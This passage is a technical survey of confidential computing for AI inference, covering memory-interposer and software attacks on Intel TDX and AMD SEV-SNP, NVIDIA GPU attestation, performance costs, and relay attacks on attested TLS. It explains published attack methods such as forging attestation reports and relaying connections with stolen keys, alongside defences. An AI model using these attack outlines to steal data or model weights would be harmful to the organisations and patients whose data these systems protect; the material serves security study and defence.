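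TEE.fail showed that an attacker can learn secrets by passively observing encrypted memory traffic with an interposer. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could match recurring ciphertexts to the data behind them. They extracted cryptographic keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP with equipment costing under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these included attestation keys from fully updated machines. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack because it stops the hypervisor from reading memory but doesn't stop someone from probing the wires.

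Battering RAM exploited the assumption that an address always leads to the same place in memory. AMD's firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts, but the attack's interposer, which cost about $50, behaves normally until the attacker switches it on. It then redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the researchers recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting. The security processor then attested to the malicious machine as if it were the legitimate one. The attack didn't work on DDR5 or on TDX.

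DDRop carried active attacks over to DDR5 by exploiting the lack of freshness. Its interposer makes chosen writes disappear, so the processor goes on using old data. The parts cost $159 in a batch of ten, not counting labour and research, and De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the design. An attacker needs one short visit to install the board and can do everything else in software. The researchers made two demonstrations on TDX:

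- **Reading another customer's machine.** They switched a running virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in the clear and restored the original state. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug flag. The victim's attestation showed no sign of what had happened.
- **Forging attestation.** They started a malicious virtual machine of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of an approved one. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

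The forgery is the more serious result for a sealed service. The hospital could check every field in a forged report, find nothing wrong, and send its notes to the attacker. The AI company might release the key to its weights in the same way. DDRop has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

### Attacks that need only software

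A malicious operator can sometimes attack a machine without physical access to it. Three attacks on SEV-SNP all exploited the assumption that the security processor and the main cores access the same memory.

Fabricked came first, in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that the attack exploited how the chip routes memory traffic during start-up. The attacker gained full access to protected memory and could forge attestation reports. The minimum firmware values quoted above are AMD's fix for this flaw.

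In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) then made the security processor work from outdated memory while the main cores held newer values. A hypervisor could use the difference to turn on debug mode in a protected virtual machine. The attack succeeded every time on the two processors they tested, and AMD accepted that it fell within the threat model.

*Mior* (2026) redirected the security processor's traffic to a device the attackers controlled. This left part of the Reverse Map Table uninitialised even though start-up finished normally, so the hypervisor could rewrite the table's protections. The team from ETH Zurich reports reading and changing a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, again through debug mode (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). The researchers also gave a malicious machine the measurement of a harmless one.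 They tested a single EPYC 9135, with ciphertext hiding on, and think that two earlier generations may be vulnerable too. Mior requires a modified BIOS, the motherboard's start-up firmware, but AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS, so SEV-SNP should stop this attacker.

Skyfall instead breaks the assumption that a protected machine leaves no data where the hypervisor can reach them. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to the way AMD's processors guess where a value is in the cache, the small fast memory on the chip. The researchers recovered a virtual machine's saved processor state and a disk encryption key. To get the key, they changed the test machine's kernel to pause at a convenient moment, so the experiment is weaker evidence than a theft from an unmodified machine would be. They say a real attacker could reach the same point by repeatedly pausing the machine from outside.

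TDX has similar leaks. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred data from a program's pattern of memory accesses. Intel expects the guest's software to prevent this by making its memory accesses independent of secrets. The AI company must therefore examine any code that looks up pieces of a patient's note in a table, because the lookups could reveal the words.

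The larger number of attacks on AMD's design doesn't establish that it is much weaker than Intel's. Some of the same researchers produced Fabricked, Staleus and Mior, which all target AMD's separate security processor, a component that Intel's TDX doesn't have. The TDX module also needed urgent repairs in the same months, and DDRop's worst results were on TDX.

### Do physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD responded in nearly the same way to all three interposer attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced no mitigation for Battering RAM because the attack lies outside the published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position on TEE.fail. Intel declined to assign Battering RAM a vulnerability number and pointed out that it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.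 Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position, and both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

The vendors are right that their specifications did not promise protection against physical attacks. Asad and colleagues even argue that the interposer attacks confirm the decision to exclude them, since they show that stopping physical attacks requires a different and far more expensive defence. Physical attacks are also harder to scale, because someone has to visit each machine.

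But customers buy confidential virtual machines to protect data from the cloud company, which owns the building where the servers run. Intel's paper describes TDX as protecting virtual machines from "the hypervisor, host OS, and cloud administrator". Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the customer must trust the cloud company as keeper of the hardware while distrusting it as operator of the hypervisor. De Meulemeester and colleagues list who might get the brief physical access their attack requires: technicians and contractors, anyone who handles the server in transit, and authorities who can legally compel access. KU Leuven (2025) made the same point about the Battering RAM attack and added that it leaves no trace.

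Separating the two roles makes sense if different people hold them. A thief with a stolen administrator's password can't walk into the data centre, and an engineer who works remotely can't install a circuit board. Confidential virtual machines give real protection against both, and against other customers on the same machine. They give much less protection against a cloud company that chooses to attack or is ordered to by a court. The industry's test is that an attack should not be economically viable, but $159 in parts and a technician's visit is a small price for the weights of a valuable model. The claim that these machines protect data from the operator is therefore too strong unless "operator" excludes anyone who can open the case.

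AMD has addressed some physical attacks even though its stated position excludes them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provides fixes for an attack that requires physical access, while saying that the attack falls outside the threat model. AMD also added the start-up check for duplicate addresses in response to an earlier physical attack. Both changes could be made in firmware, whereas ensuring freshness would probably require new hardware.

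### Defences

**Patches** work against the software attacks, but they reach customers slowly. AMD lists security-processor firmware for Mior and microcode (the processor's own updatable instructions) for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, and customers must then wait for their server maker's BIOS update. The hospital can raise the minimum version it accepts as soon as a fix exists, but it may then reject every machine the AI company has rented. If it waits, its notes may go to a machine with a publicly known flaw.

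**Stronger integrity modes** help against some physical attacks. By default, TDX uses logical integrity, which relies on the ownership bit. The optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a check value of just under 30 bits to each line of memory, calculated from the ciphertext, its address and the virtual machine's key. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. The check value takes up space otherwise used for error correction, so the memory loses some reliability.

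Cryptographic integrity doesn't detect an old line of memory replayed with its old check value, because the two still match. It would have stopped DDRop's attack from tampering with another customer's machine, which uses a different key, but it doesn't stop an attacker from forging the measurement of a machine they started themselves. A hospital that relies on TDX should ask for cryptographic integrity, but it still can't take a valid report as proof that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

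**Tamper detection** has to be largely physical. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which an attentive operator might notice. DDRop's board is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Software inside the virtual machine is unlikely to detect it. Seals, cameras and switches that detect when the case is opened are more promising. A technician presumably has to turn the server off to install the board, so an unexplained outage is a reason to inspect the machine before it receives more keys.

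Guarded sites matter most when the verifier can identify the machine it is connected to. Otherwise, an attacker can buy a server, fit an interposer at home and present reports from a genuine chip. The verifier can block this by accepting only chips known to be in a guarded building. AMD's reports can include the chip's identifier, and Intel says owners can show which machines they control through their platform certificates. Some cloud companies prefer an AMD signing key that conceals the individual chip, and the hospital would have to ask them not to use it.

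With a list of approved chips, the hospital still has to trust the guards. If the cloud company employs them, the hospital is relying on that company's locks and staff procedures instead of its software. An outside firm could inspect the site and hold the keys to the server cages, and the AI company could own the machines and rent only the space.

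## Extending protection to GPUs and other accelerators

A confidential virtual machine protects the hospital's notes only while they are in the main processor and its memory. Large models run on accelerators, which are separate chips designed for neural network arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU has its own memory and computes on unencrypted data, so both the model's weights and the notes have to leave the virtual machine.

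On an ordinary server, data pass between the processor and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards, where an attacker can record or change them. Administrators of the host can also use this connection to read the GPU's memory and change its settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that performance counters and debugging features such as memory dumps can bypass the protection. The GPU also can't fetch the data directly from the virtual machine's private memory, because the virtual machine treats attached devices as untrusted and blocks their access.

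### Native and bridged designs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator. With **native support**, the accelerator is a TEE itself. It isolates its memory, decrypts what comes in, encrypts what goes out, disables debugging and signs reports about its own state. The AI company can deliver encrypted weights and notes to it by two routes:

- **End to end, with one TEE.** Only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. Software on the main processor passes ciphertext along and needs no TEE of its own.
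- **Through the processor, with two TEEs.** A TEE on the processor decrypts the data, encrypts them again with a key that it shares with the accelerator, and sends them on.

The end-to-end route has the smaller trusted computing base, but it requires the accelerator to do all the text processing, including splitting the text into tokens. NVIDIA's GPUs use the second route and depend on a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel CPU.

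In the **bridged** design, the accelerator has no such features, or the service doesn't use them. The processor's hardware or the hypervisor allows only the TEE to reach the accelerator, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE. The data cross the connection unencrypted, so a technician with a probe could presumably read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this design is not airtight. It may be acceptable protection against a remote administrator when no native accelerator is available.

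### NVIDIA's scheme step by step

NVIDIA sold the first GPU with native support, the H100, but documents little of how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the scheme from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU:

1. **Identity.** At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the GPU's fuses and certifies the public half. According to NVIDIA, software, firmware and the host never see the private key.
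2. **Boot.** The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. It then combines a fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key, which the fused identity key certifies.
3. **Session.** The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a master secret. From it they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions.
4. **Report.** A verifier in the virtual machine sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been withdrawn, and compares the records with NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver.
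5. **Activation.** If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.
6. **Transfer.** The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides keep count of the transfers, so the GPU rejects an old ciphertext that someone sends again.

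Gu and colleagues couldn't see inside the closed software that moves prompts and weights. Asad and Grunseid supplied some of the missing evidence for a newer GPU, the B200. They copied 8.25 gigabytes from the GPU to a confidential virtual machine and observed 8.44 gigabytes passing through the decryption library.

The GPU's own memory is not encrypted, but a firewall blocks the host from accessing it (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*). Gu and colleagues tested a similar firewall around the GPU's control registers by reading all 4.2 million addresses from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do.

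NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package. The H100's memory is inside that package, so an attacker can't insert an interposer between the processor and its memory, as in the attacks on main memory. That argument is weaker for the cheaper RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are on the circuit board.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiling tool stops tracing the GPU's work, and the GPU restricts its fine-grained timers because timings could reveal secrets. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a separate debug mode to trace individual operations. The verifier should reject a GPU in that mode, just as it rejects a processor report with the debug bit set.

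Some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers readable. A malicious host can follow the progress of commands and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. The time a transfer takes can also reveal its size. The researchers didn't recover any notes or weights this way, and they reported the flaws to NVIDIA. They tested one H100 with drivers from 2024 and 2025, so later versions may differ.

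### Links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which exchange intermediate results, usually over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their paper. With the H100 generation, NVIDIA assigned each group of connected GPUs to a single customer and treated the links as private. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

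In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300 server, two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second, and two customers on the same server each saw only their own GPUs. However, attestation doesn't cover the host program that configures the switches between GPUs, or that program's routing tables. Encryption should keep misrouted traffic unreadable, but customers can't check where their traffic goes.

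### Why the two reports must belong together

The processor's report describes the software that started in the virtual machine, and the GPU's report describes the GPU. Checking them separately leaves three openings for a malicious operator:

- **The hospital checks only the processor.** The operator attaches a GPU with confidential mode off and reads the notes from its memory.
- **The hospital checks only the GPU.** The operator attaches a genuine, protected GPU to an ordinary virtual machine. The driver there holds the session keys, so the hypervisor can copy them and decrypt everything.
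- **The hospital checks both but doesn't connect them.** The operator presents a good processor report from one machine and a good GPU report from another. Both pass, although neither machine protects the notes all the way.

*Proof of Cloud* describes a similar "mix-and-match" attack using evidence from confidential virtual machines and TPMs, and prevents it by tying both to the same physical machine.

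The virtual machine can link a GPU's report to the processor's report. The hospital sends a nonce, and the virtual machine requests a GPU report containing it. The virtual machine then places a hash of the GPU report, the nonce and its own public key in the free field of the processor's report. The processor's signature now covers the GPU's evidence, so the hospital can check both reports, the nonce and the key together.

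*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) calls this nesting "unified attestation". Its design also requires later requests to come from the same network address. This makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk to another machine, though an address is weaker evidence than a hardware identity. *C8s* (2026), a design for Kubernetes clusters, also adds the GPU's evidence to the machine's combined report and treats the processor as the trust anchor. NVIDIA's attestation service accepts both kinds of evidence in one bundle.

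Nesting still depends on the software in the virtual machine. A malicious program could request a report from a protected GPU elsewhere and nest that report instead. The hospital therefore has to recognise the program's measurement, and the program has to accept a report only from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session. The program must repeat this check for every GPU that runs part of the model. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, as in some of the physical attacks described earlier, a genuine GPU report doesn't help, because the attacker's own virtual machine may hold the session keys.

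### What the protection costs

According to NVIDIA's 2026 figures, performance under confidential computing is up to 98% of normal. Three teams outside NVIDIA have also measured it. Asad and Grunseid work for a firm in the field, as do Yin and Wang, whose firm is Phala. The third team, from Mozilla's Anonym, published *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, and all the tests used Intel's TDX on the processor.

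| Measured by | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests at once, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% |
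| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, limited request rate | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B, heavy load | 13% and 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B, fixed request rate | 15% and 17% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed. The table divides by the normal speed, as the other teams do. They also found that users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token, a delay that NVIDIA's table doesn't include. Yin and Wang mostly ran each test once, so their large differences are more reliable than their small ones.

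NVIDIA's numbers are plausible for large models on tuned software, since Asad and Grunseid got similar results, but they are a poor guide to a small model on standard software. For a single H100, Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity and then testing the actual workload.

### Why small requests suffer more

The GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed in confidential mode. In Yin and Wang's test, matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication, and much of it is a fixed delay for each message.

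Asad and Grunseid found that each piece of work the processor submits to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With a 9-billion-parameter model and standard software, generating one token for each of eight requests involved about 185 submissions, which added 2.28 milliseconds, or 50%, to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. If larger requests or a bigger batch had made the normal step last 20 milliseconds, the same delay would have added only 11%.

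The added time depends on the number of submissions, so engineers can reduce it by recording a sequence of GPU operations and submitting it once. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, this cut the time from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

In confidential mode, standard software also loses time copying each finished token back to the CPU. The GPU normally computes the next token during the copy, but here the program waits for the copy to finish. On one B200, moving the wait to a separate worker and applying related patches reduced the typical loss to about 1% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on a B300 by turning off one scheduling option.

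Faster GPUs can make the relative performance loss worse, because the arithmetic takes less time while the fixed overhead remains. Yin and Wang found that one workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

Encrypting the links between GPUs adds overhead that grows with the amount of data, so protection can still slow long requests noticeably. This matters for the hospital, which sends long notes and gets back short summaries. Asad and Grunseid tested two models with 256-token answers. MiniMax-M2.7, which had parts of each layer split between GPUs, lost 9% of its performance with 4,000-token prompts and 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. They avoided this split for Qwen3.5-397B, and its loss fell from 11% to 2% as the prompts grew. The AI company could therefore save more by changing how it divides the model than by buying faster processors.

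### Accelerators available in late 2026

NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs now support confidential inference. In July 2026, Google was previewing virtual machines with protected RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026).

On 9 November, Google and AMD announced the TPU 8tx, a confidential version of Google's accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that it uses the same chip as the TPU 8t, Google's training accelerator, but replaces Google's Arm-based host processor with an AMD one. AMD says the system checks the accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Prompts and weights stay encrypted in the processor's memory and on the way to the TPU, and "hardware isolation"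 protects them while the TPU works on them.

This appears to be a native design with two TEEs. Direct access could avoid the staging buffer that slows NVIDIA's GPUs, which would be consistent with Google's claim of a near-zero performance penalty. Customers can't test the claim yet. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the system as "Coming soon", and Google had not published full specifications, prices or shipping dates.

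TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that key security details remain unpublished and that Google's documentation still says customers can't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. The announcements don't specify what a TPU's attestation report contains, who supplies its reference values or how the report is tied to AMD's. The term "hardware isolation" also doesn't establish whether the TPU encrypts its own memory. These details matter more because Google plans to let selected customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres, where Google doesn't control who can open the case.

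## How a client checks the service before sending data

Before the hospital sends any notes, its software has to get attestation reports from the processor and GPU and check them. It also has to confirm that the reports describe the machine it is connected to, which several products have failed to do.

### The exchange, message by message

Most services run the exchange over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Cocos AI, a platform for running AI jobs in confidential virtual machines, is a useful example because its developers described every step (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*). With the hospital as the client, the exchange is:

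1. **Nonce.** The hospital's software generates a random 64-byte nonce and sends it in its first TLS message.
2. **Evidence.** The service creates a new key pair inside its confidential virtual machine. It hashes the public key together with the nonce, and the processor signs a report with that hash in the free field. The service puts the report in a certificate for the key and sends the certificate back.
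3. **Appraisal.** The hospital's software recomputes the hash from the certificate's key and its own nonce, then checks the report's signature and other fields as described earlier.
4. **Decision.** If any check fails, the software closes the connection.
5. **Data.** If every check passes, the two sides complete the handshake, which is the opening part of a TLS connection, and the hospital sends its encrypted notes.

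The service that processes WhatsApp messages for Meta's AI features works similarly. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the app has AMD's root key and the minimum firmware versions built in, so a server can't supply more lenient ones.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, named the roles in this exchange in a document called RFC 9334. The service is the **attester**. The verifier judges its evidence, and the hospital is the **relying party**, which acts on the verifier's result. RFC 9334 describes two patterns:

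- **Background check.** The service sends its evidence to the hospital, which passes it to a verifier and gets a result back. The hospital chooses the verifier and can run it on its own computers, as Cocos AI's client does. It then trusts the chip maker and its own policy. With an outside verifier, it also has to trust that verifier's answers.
- **Passport.** The service sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to its clients. The hospital needs only the verifier's public key and doesn't have to understand chip makers' reports. However, it has to trust the verifier's judgement, and the result may be out of date.

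If the cloud company runs the verifier in the passport model, the hospital has to trust the operator it wants to guard against. A hospital that can maintain its own policy is therefore better off with the background-check model.

### Why genuine evidence is not enough

If the report contained the hospital's nonce but nothing about the connection, a malicious operator could answer from a separate machine and pass every check with the genuine service's report, much like the forwarded TPM quotes described earlier. The operator could then read the notes, forward them to the genuine service and return the real summary, so the hospital would have no reason to suspect anything. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this attack an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*.

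Including a hash of the connection's public key in the report prevents this. If the operator substitutes another key, the hash won't match. If the operator presents the genuine key, it can't complete the handshake without the matching private key, which should exist only inside the TEE. This arrangement is called RA-TLS, and Sasaki and colleagues explain that it originally put an Intel SGX report in an extension field of an ordinary certificate.

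The evidence must also tie the key to the approved software. Constellation's TPM evidence once tied a connection's key to a particular TPM but not to its register values. According to GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023), a privileged insider at the cloud company could have added a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster. Version 2.5.2 fixed the flaw.

An attestation report needs to include a nonce, a random value from the client, as well as the key hash. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's service, it found that the reports contained no nonce. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys and reused them indefinitely. Meta's reports now include the client's nonce.

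The client can also encrypt the notes separately, inside the TLS connection, to a key that the service has attested. A gateway that ends the TLS connection then sees only ciphertext. Gu, Chen and colleagues list Apple's service and Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service as examples of this design. It requires a second layer of encryption, and both services renew the attested key periodically rather than for each request.

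### Diversion to another machine

Even when a report is bound to a key, the hospital may not know whose machine holds that key. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and the IETF draft TLS-a, which adds freshness to the evidence. The analysis uses ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while assuming its cryptography is unbreakable.

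Server authentication failed in both RA-TLS and TLS-a. Normally, a certificate authority issues a certificate confirming that a server's key belongs to a name such as cloud.example.com. Both protocols replace that certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

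Diversion alone may do little harm, because the other machine's TEE still protects the notes. It becomes serious if the attacker has stolen the attestation key of just one machine. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, describe the steps:

1. The attacker creates a connection key on a machine they control.
2. They use the stolen attestation key to sign a report that combines this connection key with the approved software's measurement.
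3. They divert the hospital's connection to their machine, and the hospital accepts the report.

An attacker with a stolen key can forge reports until the key's certificate is on a revocation list. A hospital that relies on attestation evidence alone therefore depends on the security of the worst-protected machine of that type anywhere. TEE.fail shows that key theft is realistic, and attacks such as Fabricked can forge reports without a stolen key.

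The researchers recommend keeping the ordinary certificate and adding evidence to it. An attacker would then also need the private key for the service's certificate. This doesn't help if the AI company automatically sends that key to any machine whose report looks right, because the attacker's machine would receive it too.

### Relay attacks with a stolen connection key

Relay attacks exploit the way TLS uses a certificate. In the handshake, each side chooses a secret number and sends a public value calculated from it, called a **key share**. Each side then combines its own secret number with the other's key share, and both get the same shared secret.

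In a toy version, each side computes its share by raising 5 to its secret number and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. If the hospital chooses 3 and the service chooses 4, their shares are 28 and 43. The hospital then raises 43 to the power of 3, the service raises 28 to the power of 4, and both get the remainder 64, which is their shared secret. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way for an eavesdropper to calculate the shared secret from the two shares.

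The service doesn't use the certificate's key in this calculation, only to sign the handshake, which confirms that the share 43 is its own. Suppose the operator has obtained the certificate's private key. The operator forwards the hospital's nonce to the service and receives a genuine certificate and report. It then chooses its own secret number, 6, and sends the hospital the share 8, signed with the stolen key. The hospital and the operator both calculate 27, so the operator can read the notes even though the report contains the right nonce and key.

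Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for such attacks in seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake. They required that, for any piece of evidence,

if the client accepts it with secret x and the server issued it with secret y, then x = y.

The tests covered three secrets: the shared secret from the key shares (level 1), the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message (level 2), and the key that encrypts the client's data (level 3). Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. The table groups the seven bindings. Three of them include the early exporter, a value that both sides derive from the first handshake message.

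| What the report covers | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta, in an earlier version | None |
| A separate attestation nonce | No product named | None |
| The server's public key | No product named | None |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated design | None |
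| Early exporter, alone, with the nonce, or with the nonce and public key | The IETF draft | Level 1 |
| The researchers' proposed fix | | Level 2 |

The researchers found relay attacks on all seven. When the report covers only a nonce, the attacker doesn't need a stolen key. Sardar (2026) concludes in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* that evidence sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at most. The service has to sign its evidence before the server's final message, but the key that protects the notes depends on the handshake up to that message.

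How serious this is depends on how an attacker could get the private key. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the analysis but argue that Cocos AI's protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory might be able to read the notes there anyway. Cocos AI also creates a new key for each connection, so the attacker has to steal it during the handshake.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways a key can leak. The service may receive the key from outside or generate it from poor random numbers. Some of AMD's Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. These possibilities justify a stronger binding, although the paper doesn't show that the random-number flaw compromised any of the affected products.

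The researchers who found the relay flaw compare its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with 5.9 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence because TEE.fail, which exposed attestation keys, has no score.

### How vendors and the IETF responded

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) names only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The researchers list more products, and the vendors' responses differed:

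- **Cocos AI** acknowledged the attack publicly in February 2026 and planned to adopt the researchers' level 2 fix. In August it disclosed two further critical flaws. One allowed its software to accept AMD evidence with an empty free field, which removes the binding altogether.
- **Edgeless Systems** published an advisory for Contrast in July.
- **The Confidential Computing Consortium** archived its demonstration code in July.
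- **Privasys**, another vendor, stopped using evidence in the handshake in September and moved the check to after it.

In September the researchers considered both Contrast and Meta's service still vulnerable. Meta's October description says the attestation report covers the public key and the client's nonce, but that combination failed in the researchers' analysis.

The IETF draft that the researchers had analysed was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July. A successor still puts evidence in the handshake, and the researchers consider it vulnerable too. SEAT, the working group now responsible for attested connections, has formal analysis in its charter. The researchers' call to abandon evidence in the handshake is also only a draft, not an IETF decision.

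They prefer **post-handshake attestation**. The hospital first makes an ordinary TLS connection, including the usual certificate check. It then sends a nonce over that connection, receives evidence and holds back its notes until the evidence passes. It can repeat the attestation later without reconnecting. In April Sardar, who co-authored the IETF draft that specifies this method, knew of no attacks on it, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it is secure.

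Another approach is to make the private key harder to steal. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) proposes protecting the key with an SVSM, software that runs at the most privileged level of a confidential virtual machine.

### Session attestation for unmodified services

Changing the TLS software of an existing service can be expensive. In September 2026, Gu, Chen and colleagues proposed TLSLatch, which leaves the application, TLS library and certificates unchanged. It adds one program inside the confidential virtual machine and another on the client's computer:

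1. The hospital's first TLS message goes out normally. The client program then holds back everything else the hospital tries to send on that connection.
2. The service replies with its key share. The server program sees the share on the network connection, checks that it came from an active connection on the same machine, and requests a report containing the share's hash.
3. The client program compares that hash with the share the hospital actually received, and checks the rest of the report.
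4. If everything matches, the client program releases the held messages. The connection then continues as ordinary TLS, without further encryption.

In the toy example, the report contains the hash of 43. An operator who sends the share 8 fails the check. If the operator forwards 43, the check succeeds, but the operator can't read the notes because it doesn't know the secret number 4.

Gu, Chen and colleagues argue that a relay succeeds under the condition

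T ∧ (R ∨ B)

where T means that the attacker can pass the service's identity check, R that they control a machine whose evidence the client accepts, and B that they have copied the secret to which the evidence is bound. In many designs, the certificate's private key gives the attacker both T and B. TLSLatch separates them, because B now requires a secret number that the service uses for only one connection.

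TLSLatch does not prevent R, because an attacker who has the certificate's key and a compromised machine of an approved type can still succeed. It may also improve only slightly on Cocos AI, which already used a new certificate key for each connection. An attacker who can copy that key from the TEE could probably copy the secret number too. TLSLatch helps most when a service keeps the same certificate key for months.

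The security argument assumes that the kernel, TLS library and server program inside the virtual machine are all trustworthy. It covers only full handshakes, so the service must turn off TLS features that resume an earlier session or send data before the handshake finishes.

In tests, TLSLatch completed one-kilobyte requests, about the size of a short patient note, 57 to 66% faster than an open-source gateway that wraps the whole TLS connection in a second encrypted tunnel. The server used confidential virtual machines on processors from the Chinese company Hygon, so the results may differ on AMD or Intel processors.

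### What runs, but not where

The same software has the same measurement in a guarded data centre and in an attacker's workshop, so the hospital can't use the measurement to tell where the machine is. It needs to know because several attacks require someone to open the machine's case. It may also have a legal duty to keep patient data in one country. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues note that the cloud company is the only source of information about a machine's location.

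The most practical solution is to check the chip's identifier against a list of approved chips. Meta takes a step in this direction by recording its AMD chips' certificates in a log run by Cloudflare, where researchers can inspect them. An attacker's own server should then fail the check unless someone adds its chip to the log.

The hospital still needs a trustworthy way to get the list, a problem that participants in the IETF discussion have also raised. The identifier fields in reports are often empty, and a malicious operator could supply the identifier of a compromised machine. An identifier also shows only which chip signed the report, so the hospital has to rely on whoever compiled the list to know where that chip is.

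**A cloud company's TPM** could provide further evidence. *Proof of Cloud* ties a confidential virtual machine's evidence to the TPM in the same physical machine. If the cloud company certifies that TPM as its own, an attacker's server at home can't produce matching evidence. Because the cloud company issues the certificate, this protects the hospital from outsiders but not from a dishonest cloud company.

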